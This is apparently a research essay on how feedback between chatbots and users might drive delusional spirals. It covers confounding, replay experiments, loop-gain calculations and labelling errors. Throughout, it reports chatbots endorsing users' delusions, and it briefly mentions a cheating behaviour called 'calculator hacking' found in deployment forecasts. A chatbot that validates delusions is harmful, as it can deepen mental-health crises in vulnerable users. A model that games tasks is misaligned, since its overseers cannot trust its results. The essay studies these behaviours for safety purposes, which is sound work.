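The likelihood-ratio test relies on an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Despite the name, this shows that one series helps predict the other, not that it causes it. For example, a falling barometer improves storm forecasts even for someone who knows every past storm, but it doesn't cause storms. Changes in air pressure drive both the barometer reading and the weather.

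A user's state of mind can influence both his messages and the chatbot's replies. In an invented example, a bookkeeper is sleepless and elated on half of his evenings. He endorses a delusion in 50 percent of his messages on those evenings and 5 percent on the others. The chatbot has no effect on him, but it responds to his excited tone, even in messages that aren't labeled as endorsing the delusion. It endorses the delusion in 60 percent of its replies on elated evenings and 10 percent on calm ones.

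If his latest message was not labeled as endorsing the delusion but the chatbot's reply endorses it anyway, there is a 39 percent chance that his next message will too. If the reply doesn't endorse it, the chance is 14 percent. The reply helps predict his next message because it reflects what kind of evening he is having, which the yes-or-no label on his own message partly misses. Taking more of his earlier messages into account would narrow the gap, but some gap would remain as long as the replies carried information about the evening that his own labels lacked.

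In real cases, something outside the conversation can drive both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Shah and Morrin describe a patient whose behaviour had been escalating for a week when he reached the emergency department. His drug use could have made his messages more delusional, and those messages could have shaped the chatbot's replies. A transcript would then show replies followed by more delusional messages, even if the replies had no effect on him.

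This explanation also accounts for how long the influence lasts. A sleepless night affects every message until morning, so the chatbot's replies would keep predicting the user's messages for many turns. A lasting mood could equally produce the same slow fading of influence from chatbot to user as lasting persuasion. The chatbot's self-influence has a similar alternative explanation. A conversation about faster-than-light travel may keep receiving the label until the subject changes, whether or not the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

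A user's later messages can't have caused the chatbot's earlier replies. The test also rejects the simplest one-way account, in which only the user's own labelled history matters, because including the chatbot's history improved the forecast. If it hadn't, the feedback theory would have been in serious trouble, but a hidden cause could also explain the improvement. Mehta and colleagues describe temporal dependence as necessary but not sufficient for causation, and warn that unobserved confounding could affect their estimates.

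The labels also assign zero to both a reply that firmly disputes the delusion and a reply about the weather, so the model can't show whether pushing back would have helped.

### No conversations that stayed sound

All 19 participants reported harm or had relatives who reported it for them, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The data include ordinary exchanges by the same people, but no comparison group of users who brought an equally odd idea to a chatbot, discussed it at length and did not become delusional.

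Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell which of the estimates are specific to spirals. Perhaps chatbots follow everyone with a strength near 5.68, and most people lose interest. The difference between them and the 19 would then be in b, in a or in their lives outside the conversation. Selection could also have inflated b, because people whose delusions seemed to follow the chatbot's lead are more likely to blame it, join a support group and donate their logs than people who were already unwell before they used it.

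In the simulated study *AI Psychosis*, a language model imitated Reddit users in 34-turn conversations with three families of chatbot. One group of users posted frequently in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. The other group was otherwise similar but never posted about mental health. Delusional language increased steadily in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second. Both groups talked to the same chatbots, so the difference must have come from the simulated users. But the model imitated each person from five old posts and may have exaggerated whatever those posts contained. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how the first group would have fared without one.

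Sarma's group may provide real logs for such a comparison. The researchers are inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chatbot conversations, which they will compare with what they know about each patient's mental health. The study will include people with depression, mania and psychosis, whether or not they blame a chatbot for their condition.

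## Which parameters can be estimated from conversation logs

Even with a comparison group like Sarma's, conversation logs record everything the chatbot wrote but only what the user chose to type. A researcher can feed an old conversation back into a language model, change one message and see what the model writes instead, but cannot repeat the conversation in this way with a user such as the bookkeeper.

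| Quantity | Evidence in a log | Main confounder | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (user to chatbot) | Replies to two versions of one message | Memory and hidden instructions missing from the log | Good, by replay |
| d (chatbot to itself) | Replies after a change to its own earlier replies | The same, plus edited histories that no longer make sense | Good, by replay |
| b (chatbot to user) | The user's next message after replies that do or don't endorse the belief | The user's state of mind | Poor, unless chance decides the reply |
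| a (user's persistence) | Whether the belief returns after a break | Lasting moods and outside events | Poor |
| u (outside input) | Gaps between sessions, pasted text, mentions of other people | The user's choice of what to mention | Very poor |
| Ceilings | Responses that flatten as conviction or validation grows | Yes-or-no labels | Good for the chatbot, very poor for the user |
| Threshold (L = 1) | A calculation from a, b, c and d | Errors in all four | Poor |

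### Replaying the chatbot's side

To estimate c, a researcher cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and writes a second version of that message that expresses less conviction. In the bookkeeper's log, for example, "I have found a cycle" could become "I wonder whether there is a cycle". The same model then answers both versions many times. Any consistent difference between the replies must come from the wording of that message, because nothing else differs. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) applies this method to conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on a task involving a board. Rewriting a single remark changed the assistant's next move in the predicted direction in four models from three providers.

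Editing the chatbot's earlier replies instead gives an estimate of d. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method they call "Turn Surgery". They replaced one earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", supplied the user's recorded later messages, and had the model write its remaining replies afresh. They chose 237 conversations, about programming, arithmetic and similar tasks, in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer, but 57.6 percent of all replacements made no difference. A few replies therefore account for most of the influence, which a constant d cannot represent.

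Replacing replies also shortens the history, and the shorter history alone could affect the model. To check, Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies in a subset of conversations, once with a single "Acknowledged" and once with that word repeated to the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 and 0.068 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rise came almost entirely from changing the replies' content rather than their length.

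A conversation can stop making sense when the chatbot's replies are edited. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*) reran real conversations with the chatbot's replies removed or shortened, and found that only 36.4 percent of users' later messages were self-contained. If the bookkeeper writes "use the second name you suggested" and the history contains only "Acknowledged", the next reply will mostly reflect the missing list. One-sentence summaries of the old replies worked better, and often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history. For a delusional conversation, a summary that kept the list of names and dropped the praise would test d more fairly.

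A replay must also reproduce the conditions of the original product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replays at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They had new models write the next reply in these conversations, then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour with its rate after release. The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as forecast. The biggest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the live product. Without those differences, no forecast for that model would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Researchers who work from donated transcripts, without the product's memory or hidden instructions,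 should expect larger errors than OpenAI's.

### Why replay stops at the user

After each new reply, a replay can only continue with the message that the user sent in response to the old one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an invented example about email. Two models do equally well on routine emails, and one is better at difficult ones. Its routine drafts are also more impressive, so its users then ask for difficult emails, where it fails more often than on routine ones. Over two rounds it succeeds 81 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the weaker model. A replay would therefore rank the better model first, even though it would do worse in a live trial. Similarly, a less agreeable chatbot could look only slightly safer in a replay but be much safer in use, because its users would write different messages.

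A developer could capture b in a live trial that randomly assigns users to more and less agreeable versions of the chatbot, but feedback makes such trials noisy. Li analyses a linear loop without persistence, in which L is bc. In long conversations, the feedback multiplies the variance of each user's average outcome by 1/(1 − L)². The trial therefore needs four times as many users as it would without feedback if L is 0.5, and a hundred times as many if L is 0.9. Once L reaches 1, longer conversations make the estimate less precise.

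Existing logs may contain a natural version of this trial, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. The same conversation can lead to an endorsement on one run and a neutral reply on another, and the user's mood can affect the reply only through the text that the model receives. Suppose a researcher replays the bookkeeper's conversation up to a certain message a hundred times, and the model endorses the cycle 60 times. The original reply then had about a 60% chance of endorsing it, and given the text, whether it did was unrelated to how he had slept. With thousands of such replies, the researcher could match cases with similar odds and compare what users wrote after an endorsement and after a neutral reply. This would estimate the effect of one reply on the next message without confounding by mood. It requires the original model, everything the model received, and any replies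 that the user rejected. A developer's records could meet these conditions, but the donated logs don't.

The best evidence on a, the user's persistence, comes from breaks between conversations. If a product stores no memory, validation starts at zero in each new conversation, so any conviction in the first message must have survived in the user or come from outside. Comparing first messages after an hour, a day and a week would show how quickly the belief fades. But this comparison would overstate a, because people don't return at random. The bookkeeper opens a chat about the lottery on evenings when the lottery is on his mind, and leaves no log on the others.

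The model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* probably errs in the opposite direction, because it resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. If the user's conviction carries over, the model treats it as part of his constant baseline and underestimates his persistence. The reset has the same effect on d when the product stores memories.

### Outside input and ceilings

A log contains only weak evidence of outside input. During a two-day gap, the bookkeeper could have been visiting his daughter or alone with his lottery tables. Pasted text is weak evidence of outside information because the user chose it and sometimes a chatbot wrote it, as with the ritual message that one participant copied between conversations. Users also mention other people selectively. The bookkeeper may report his daughter's objection only when he wants help answering it.

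Unobserved outside input also distorts the other estimates, because lasting input can be mistaken for persistence in the user's conviction. Suppose half of a user's conviction survives each turn (a = 0.5), and he also receives random outside input, 80 percent of which carries over from turn to turn. Successive values of his conviction then have a correlation of (0.5 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.93. A researcher who can't see the input would estimate a as 0.93 instead of 0.5. With d at 0.5 and b and c at 0.4, this error raises the calculated L from 0.64 to about 4.5, so the researcher would mistake a stable loop for a runaway one.

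The chatbot's ceiling is easier to find. Researchers can replay a long conversation with the last message worded at several levels of certainty and see where the replies level off. The existing yes-or-no labels can't show where that happens. Moore and colleagues' annotating model scored each message from 0 to 10, but the score reflected how well the message fitted the category, and the team then converted it to yes or no, using a cutoff of 7 for most categories.

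Even perfect labels of the user's messages would not reveal the ceiling on his belief, because a user who is 99 percent certain and one who is 99.999 percent certain may type the same sentence. Endorsement can also fall as conviction rises. Once the bookkeeper takes the cycle for granted, he may stop asserting it and ask for help with a letter to the lottery commission. Another user may assert more than he believes to see what the chatbot will do.

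### What the four pathways imply

The published estimates for the four pathways allow a rough calculation of the loop gain, which *The Dynamics of Delusion* doesn't attempt. All the results below use the paper's average parameters.

If a speaker endorses a delusion in a fraction p of messages, the running total z on a pathway settles where z = e^(−λ)(z + p), so z = p/(e^λ − 1). The pathway then adds pβ/(e^λ − 1) to the log-odds of a delusional message. The long-run weight, β/(e^λ − 1), is 0.92 from chatbot to user, 1.61 from user to chatbot, 4.03 from the chatbot to itself and 3.00 from the user to themselves.

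Suppose the two sides alternate, one message each, and let h and k be the shares of delusional messages from the user and the chatbot. Replacing each yes-or-no label with its average gives

log-odds of h = −2.98 + 0.92k + 3.00h

log-odds of k = −2.57 + 1.61h + 4.03k

These equations have one solution, with h at 6.4 percent and k at 12.2 percent.

Finding the gain there requires multiplying each weight by p(1 − p), which converts a small change in log-odds into a change in probability. This factor is 0.060 for the user and 0.107 for the chatbot. The dominant gain, which is the spectral radius of the four resulting effects, is 0.47, so disturbances die out. It includes each side's influence on itself, and the chatbot's self-influence alone accounts for 0.43. The loop gain L is 0.02 and covers only the influence that travels from one side to the other and back, including persistence.

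The table repeats the calculation without the chatbot's influence on the user, and with the chatbot's self-influence one standard deviation above average (a β of 1.65 instead of 1.25).

| Setting | Delusional user messages | Delusional chatbot messages | Dominant gain | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average parameters | 6.4% | 12.2% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Average, no influence on the user | 5.7% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0 |
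| Higher self-influence, lower state | 7.0% | 19% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Higher self-influence, upper state | 16% | 94% | 0.49 | 0.03 |

With average parameters, the chatbot's influence adds less than one percentage point to the user's rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user and chatbot drive each other towards certainty.

The gain is low partly because delusional messages are rare in this solution. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50 percent, where it is 0.25. If the user and chatbot each endorsed delusions in half their messages, the dominant gain would be 1.21, and the chatbot's self-influence alone would contribute 1.01. With average baselines, these rates would still drift back down, but small differences between two such conversations would grow for a while. The published 95 percent interval for the strength of the chatbot's self-influence implies a contribution between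 0.85 and 1.16, so we can't tell from the data whether it is above or below 1.

Self-influence can create two stable states by itself only if its long-run weight exceeds 4, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. The average chatbot's weight is 4.03, just above that limit. A chatbot one standard deviation above average has a weight of 5.32 and can settle at either 19 or 94 percent. The boundary between these states is about 30 percent, so a few endorsements in a row could move the chatbot across it.

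The parameter b also matters most in the upper state. When the chatbot's rate is 94 percent, the user's is 16 percent, compared with 5.7 percent if the chatbot had no influence on him. L is still only 0.03, because a chatbot that already endorses nearly everything has little room to respond if the user becomes more convinced. In a typical spiral in these equations, the chatbot's rate stays high and the user's rises part of the way toward it.

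### Why the real rates are higher

The participants endorsed delusions in 15.3 percent of their messages and the chatbots in 28.6 percent, more than twice the rates the model gives for average parameters. Differences between people probably explain most of the gap. If a user's baseline and their chatbot's baseline were both one standard deviation above average, the user would settle at 77 percent and the chatbot at 97 percent. If both baselines were one standard deviation below average, the rates would be 2 and 4 percent. Averaging the rates of such different users therefore gives a much higher figure than the rate for a user with average parameters. The heaviest users also contribute most of the messages, so they have more influence on the observed rates.

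Clustering raises the predicted rates a little further, because delusional messages come in bursts, and at low rates a burst raises the chance of another endorsement by more than a quiet stretch lowers it. A rough correction for this brings the predicted rates to about 7 and 15 percent. The resets weaken both explanations, since each new conversation starts from the baselines alone, which correspond to 4.8 percent for the user and 7.1 percent for the chatbot.

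All these averages describe people who had already spiralled, and 19 participants is a small sample for estimating how much users differ. However, the two states still appear if the standard deviation of the chatbot's self-influence is 0.28, the bottom of its published interval, instead of 0.40.

### What mislabelled messages do to the estimates

The feedback model treats every label as correct, but the small check against human raters, combined with the overall rates, implies that the annotating model wrongly flags about 10 percent of sound chatbot messages and 6 percent of sound user messages.

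An invented example shows how labelling errors affect the estimate of b. Suppose an endorsing reply raises the chance of a delusional user message from 7 to 30 percent, a slope of 1.74 in log-odds. A quarter of the replies labelled as endorsing do not endorse the delusion, so the true rate of delusional messages after replies with that label is 24 percent. Some replies without the label do endorse it, which raises the true rate after unlabelled replies to 8.5 percent. Errors in labelling the user messages then change the two measured rates to 24 and 12 percent. The estimated slope is 0.82, less than half the true one.

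If errors have halved all four slopes, L is underestimated by much more than a factor of two. Doubling the weights at the average case's message rates raises L from 0.02 to 0.44, mainly because the chatbot's self-influence then comes close to 1. The low L is therefore weak evidence against the feedback theory.

Annotation errors can also make the chatbot appear to influence users when it does not. The annotating model was given the preceding messages, so a delusional reply may have made it more likely to label the user's next message delusional. Suppose 12.8 percent of user messages are delusional whatever the chatbot writes. If the annotator wrongly flags 10 percent of non-delusional messages after an endorsing reply and 4 percent after other replies, the estimated slope is 0.39 instead of zero. To correct for this, researchers would need people to rate several hundred messages without seeing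 the previous reply.

### Other ways to fit the loop

An autoregression, the simplest alternative, predicts each side's next value from both sides' latest values. Dohnány and colleagues used one on their simulated conversations. Errors in the labels bias an autoregression's estimates. Suppose 80 percent of a user's conviction survives each turn, and half of the variation in the labels comes from error. The labels then have a correlation of 0.40 from one turn to the next and 0.32 across two turns, so the autoregression would estimate persistence at about 0.40 instead of 0.80.

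A state-space model avoids this by treating conviction as a hidden quantity that the labels reflect imperfectly. Error lowers both correlations by the same proportion, so their ratio, 0.32/0.40, recovers the true 0.8. *The Dynamics of Delusion* calls its running totals latent states, but it calculates them exactly from the labels and so doesn't correct for errors in them. Fitting a state-space model still wouldn't show whether the lasting quantity was a conviction or a mood.

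*Drift No More?* (2025) applies a simple dynamical model to the chatbot's side, measuring how far replies drift from their original course over many turns. The drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. The tests used text-rewriting tasks and simulated customers, but the same approach could measure the level at which a chatbot's endorsement settles in replays of delusional conversations.

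Self-exciting point processes, also called Hawkes processes, use message times. Each event raises the rate of later events, and the increase then decays. In *HawkesLLM* (2026), which simulates text passing between agents, the total effect of one source on another is the initial increase divided by its decay rate. The weight β/(e^λ − 1) is the turn-by-turn counterpart, and the two are nearly equal when decay is slow. The branching ratio is the spectral radius of the matrix of these totals. With a single type of event, it is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. A cascade dies out if the branching ratio is below 1.

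*The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) fits such a model to a group chat using only the times and senders of messages. The model lets messages that start an exchange have different effects from replies, which the standard version fails to separate in simulated data. This distinction would suit logs of delusional conversations, where a message introducing a new idea may have more effect than another reply agreeing with it. Timestamps would also show nights and breaks, which turn counts ignore. But if the bookkeeper writes more on sleepless nights, a model with a constant background rate will attribute the extra messages to earlier ones and overstate the branching ratio. The planned data release from *The Dynamics of Delusion* leaves out timestamps to protect participants, so outside researchers won't be able to fit such a model to it.

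Model updates offer a kind of natural experiment, because their timing doesn't depend on any one user's mood. If the chatbot's endorsement dropped overnight and users' messages changed within days, the ratio of the second change to the first would estimate the chatbot's influence. Qiu and colleagues used a related design on WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations, to test whether the trend in the diversity of users' ideas changed when the site switched to a new GPT version. For moral, political and religious ideas, the trend in their main measure turned downward at all three switches they could test. An analysis of the most active 1 percent of users that controlled for who was writing also found downward changes on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

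An update changes a chatbot's style and abilities as well as its agreeableness, so the ratio would reflect all of these changes. Behaviour also shifts between updates. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in service than when a new model replaced it, although changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of this variation.

### Early warnings of a tipping point

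A system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances. Its successive values become more alike, which raises their autocorrelation, and they move further from the average, which raises their variance. In a one-variable linear model, the autocorrelation equals the share r of a disturbance that survives each turn. The variance is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), so it is about four times as large at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.5. In principle, a researcher could use a log to detect that a user was nearing the tipping point without estimating a, b, c or d.

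Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, looked for these signals in 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. The paper's model of failing cooperation has the same S-shaped curve as the chatbot's self-influence above, and also needs a weight above 4 to tip. The autocorrelation of the differences in the two sides' vocabulary tended to rise over the last five turns before an attack, while it fell in discussions that stayed civil. The variance of those differences fell in both groups, and faster in the discussions that ended in an attack, instead of rising as predicted. Litchiowong suggests that the variance peaks earlier and then collapses, which would make it hard to use as a warning.

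Prediction was also weak. The best set of signals from the first 60 percent of a discussion scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one of the four signals tested in 1,169 Reddit debates was statistically significant. Litchiowong also acknowledges that observational data can't directly supply the model's parameters.

Attempts using conversations with AI have done no better. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) tried to detect sudden improvements and declines in people's relationships with an AI over repeated sessions. Even with data from the session when the change happened, average scores were 0.215 for improvements and 0.143 for declines, where 1 is perfect. Both kinds of change were rare, which makes high scores hard to reach.

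High autocorrelation can also be a false alarm. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) finds that it stays high in some simulated rumours because they are barely changing. Messages from a user who has endorsed the same belief in every one for a month would also show high autocorrelation. A warning may also appear on only one side of the loop. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes coupled systems in which only the upstream one gives a usable warning. In the calculation with higher self-influence, the chatbot is upstream, so it would be better to look for a warning in its replies than in the user's messages.

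Most conversations are too short to estimate these parameters. By the standard formula for sampling error, distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes about 144 user messages, and everything else must stay constant throughout. The median conversation in the donated logs has about seven user messages.
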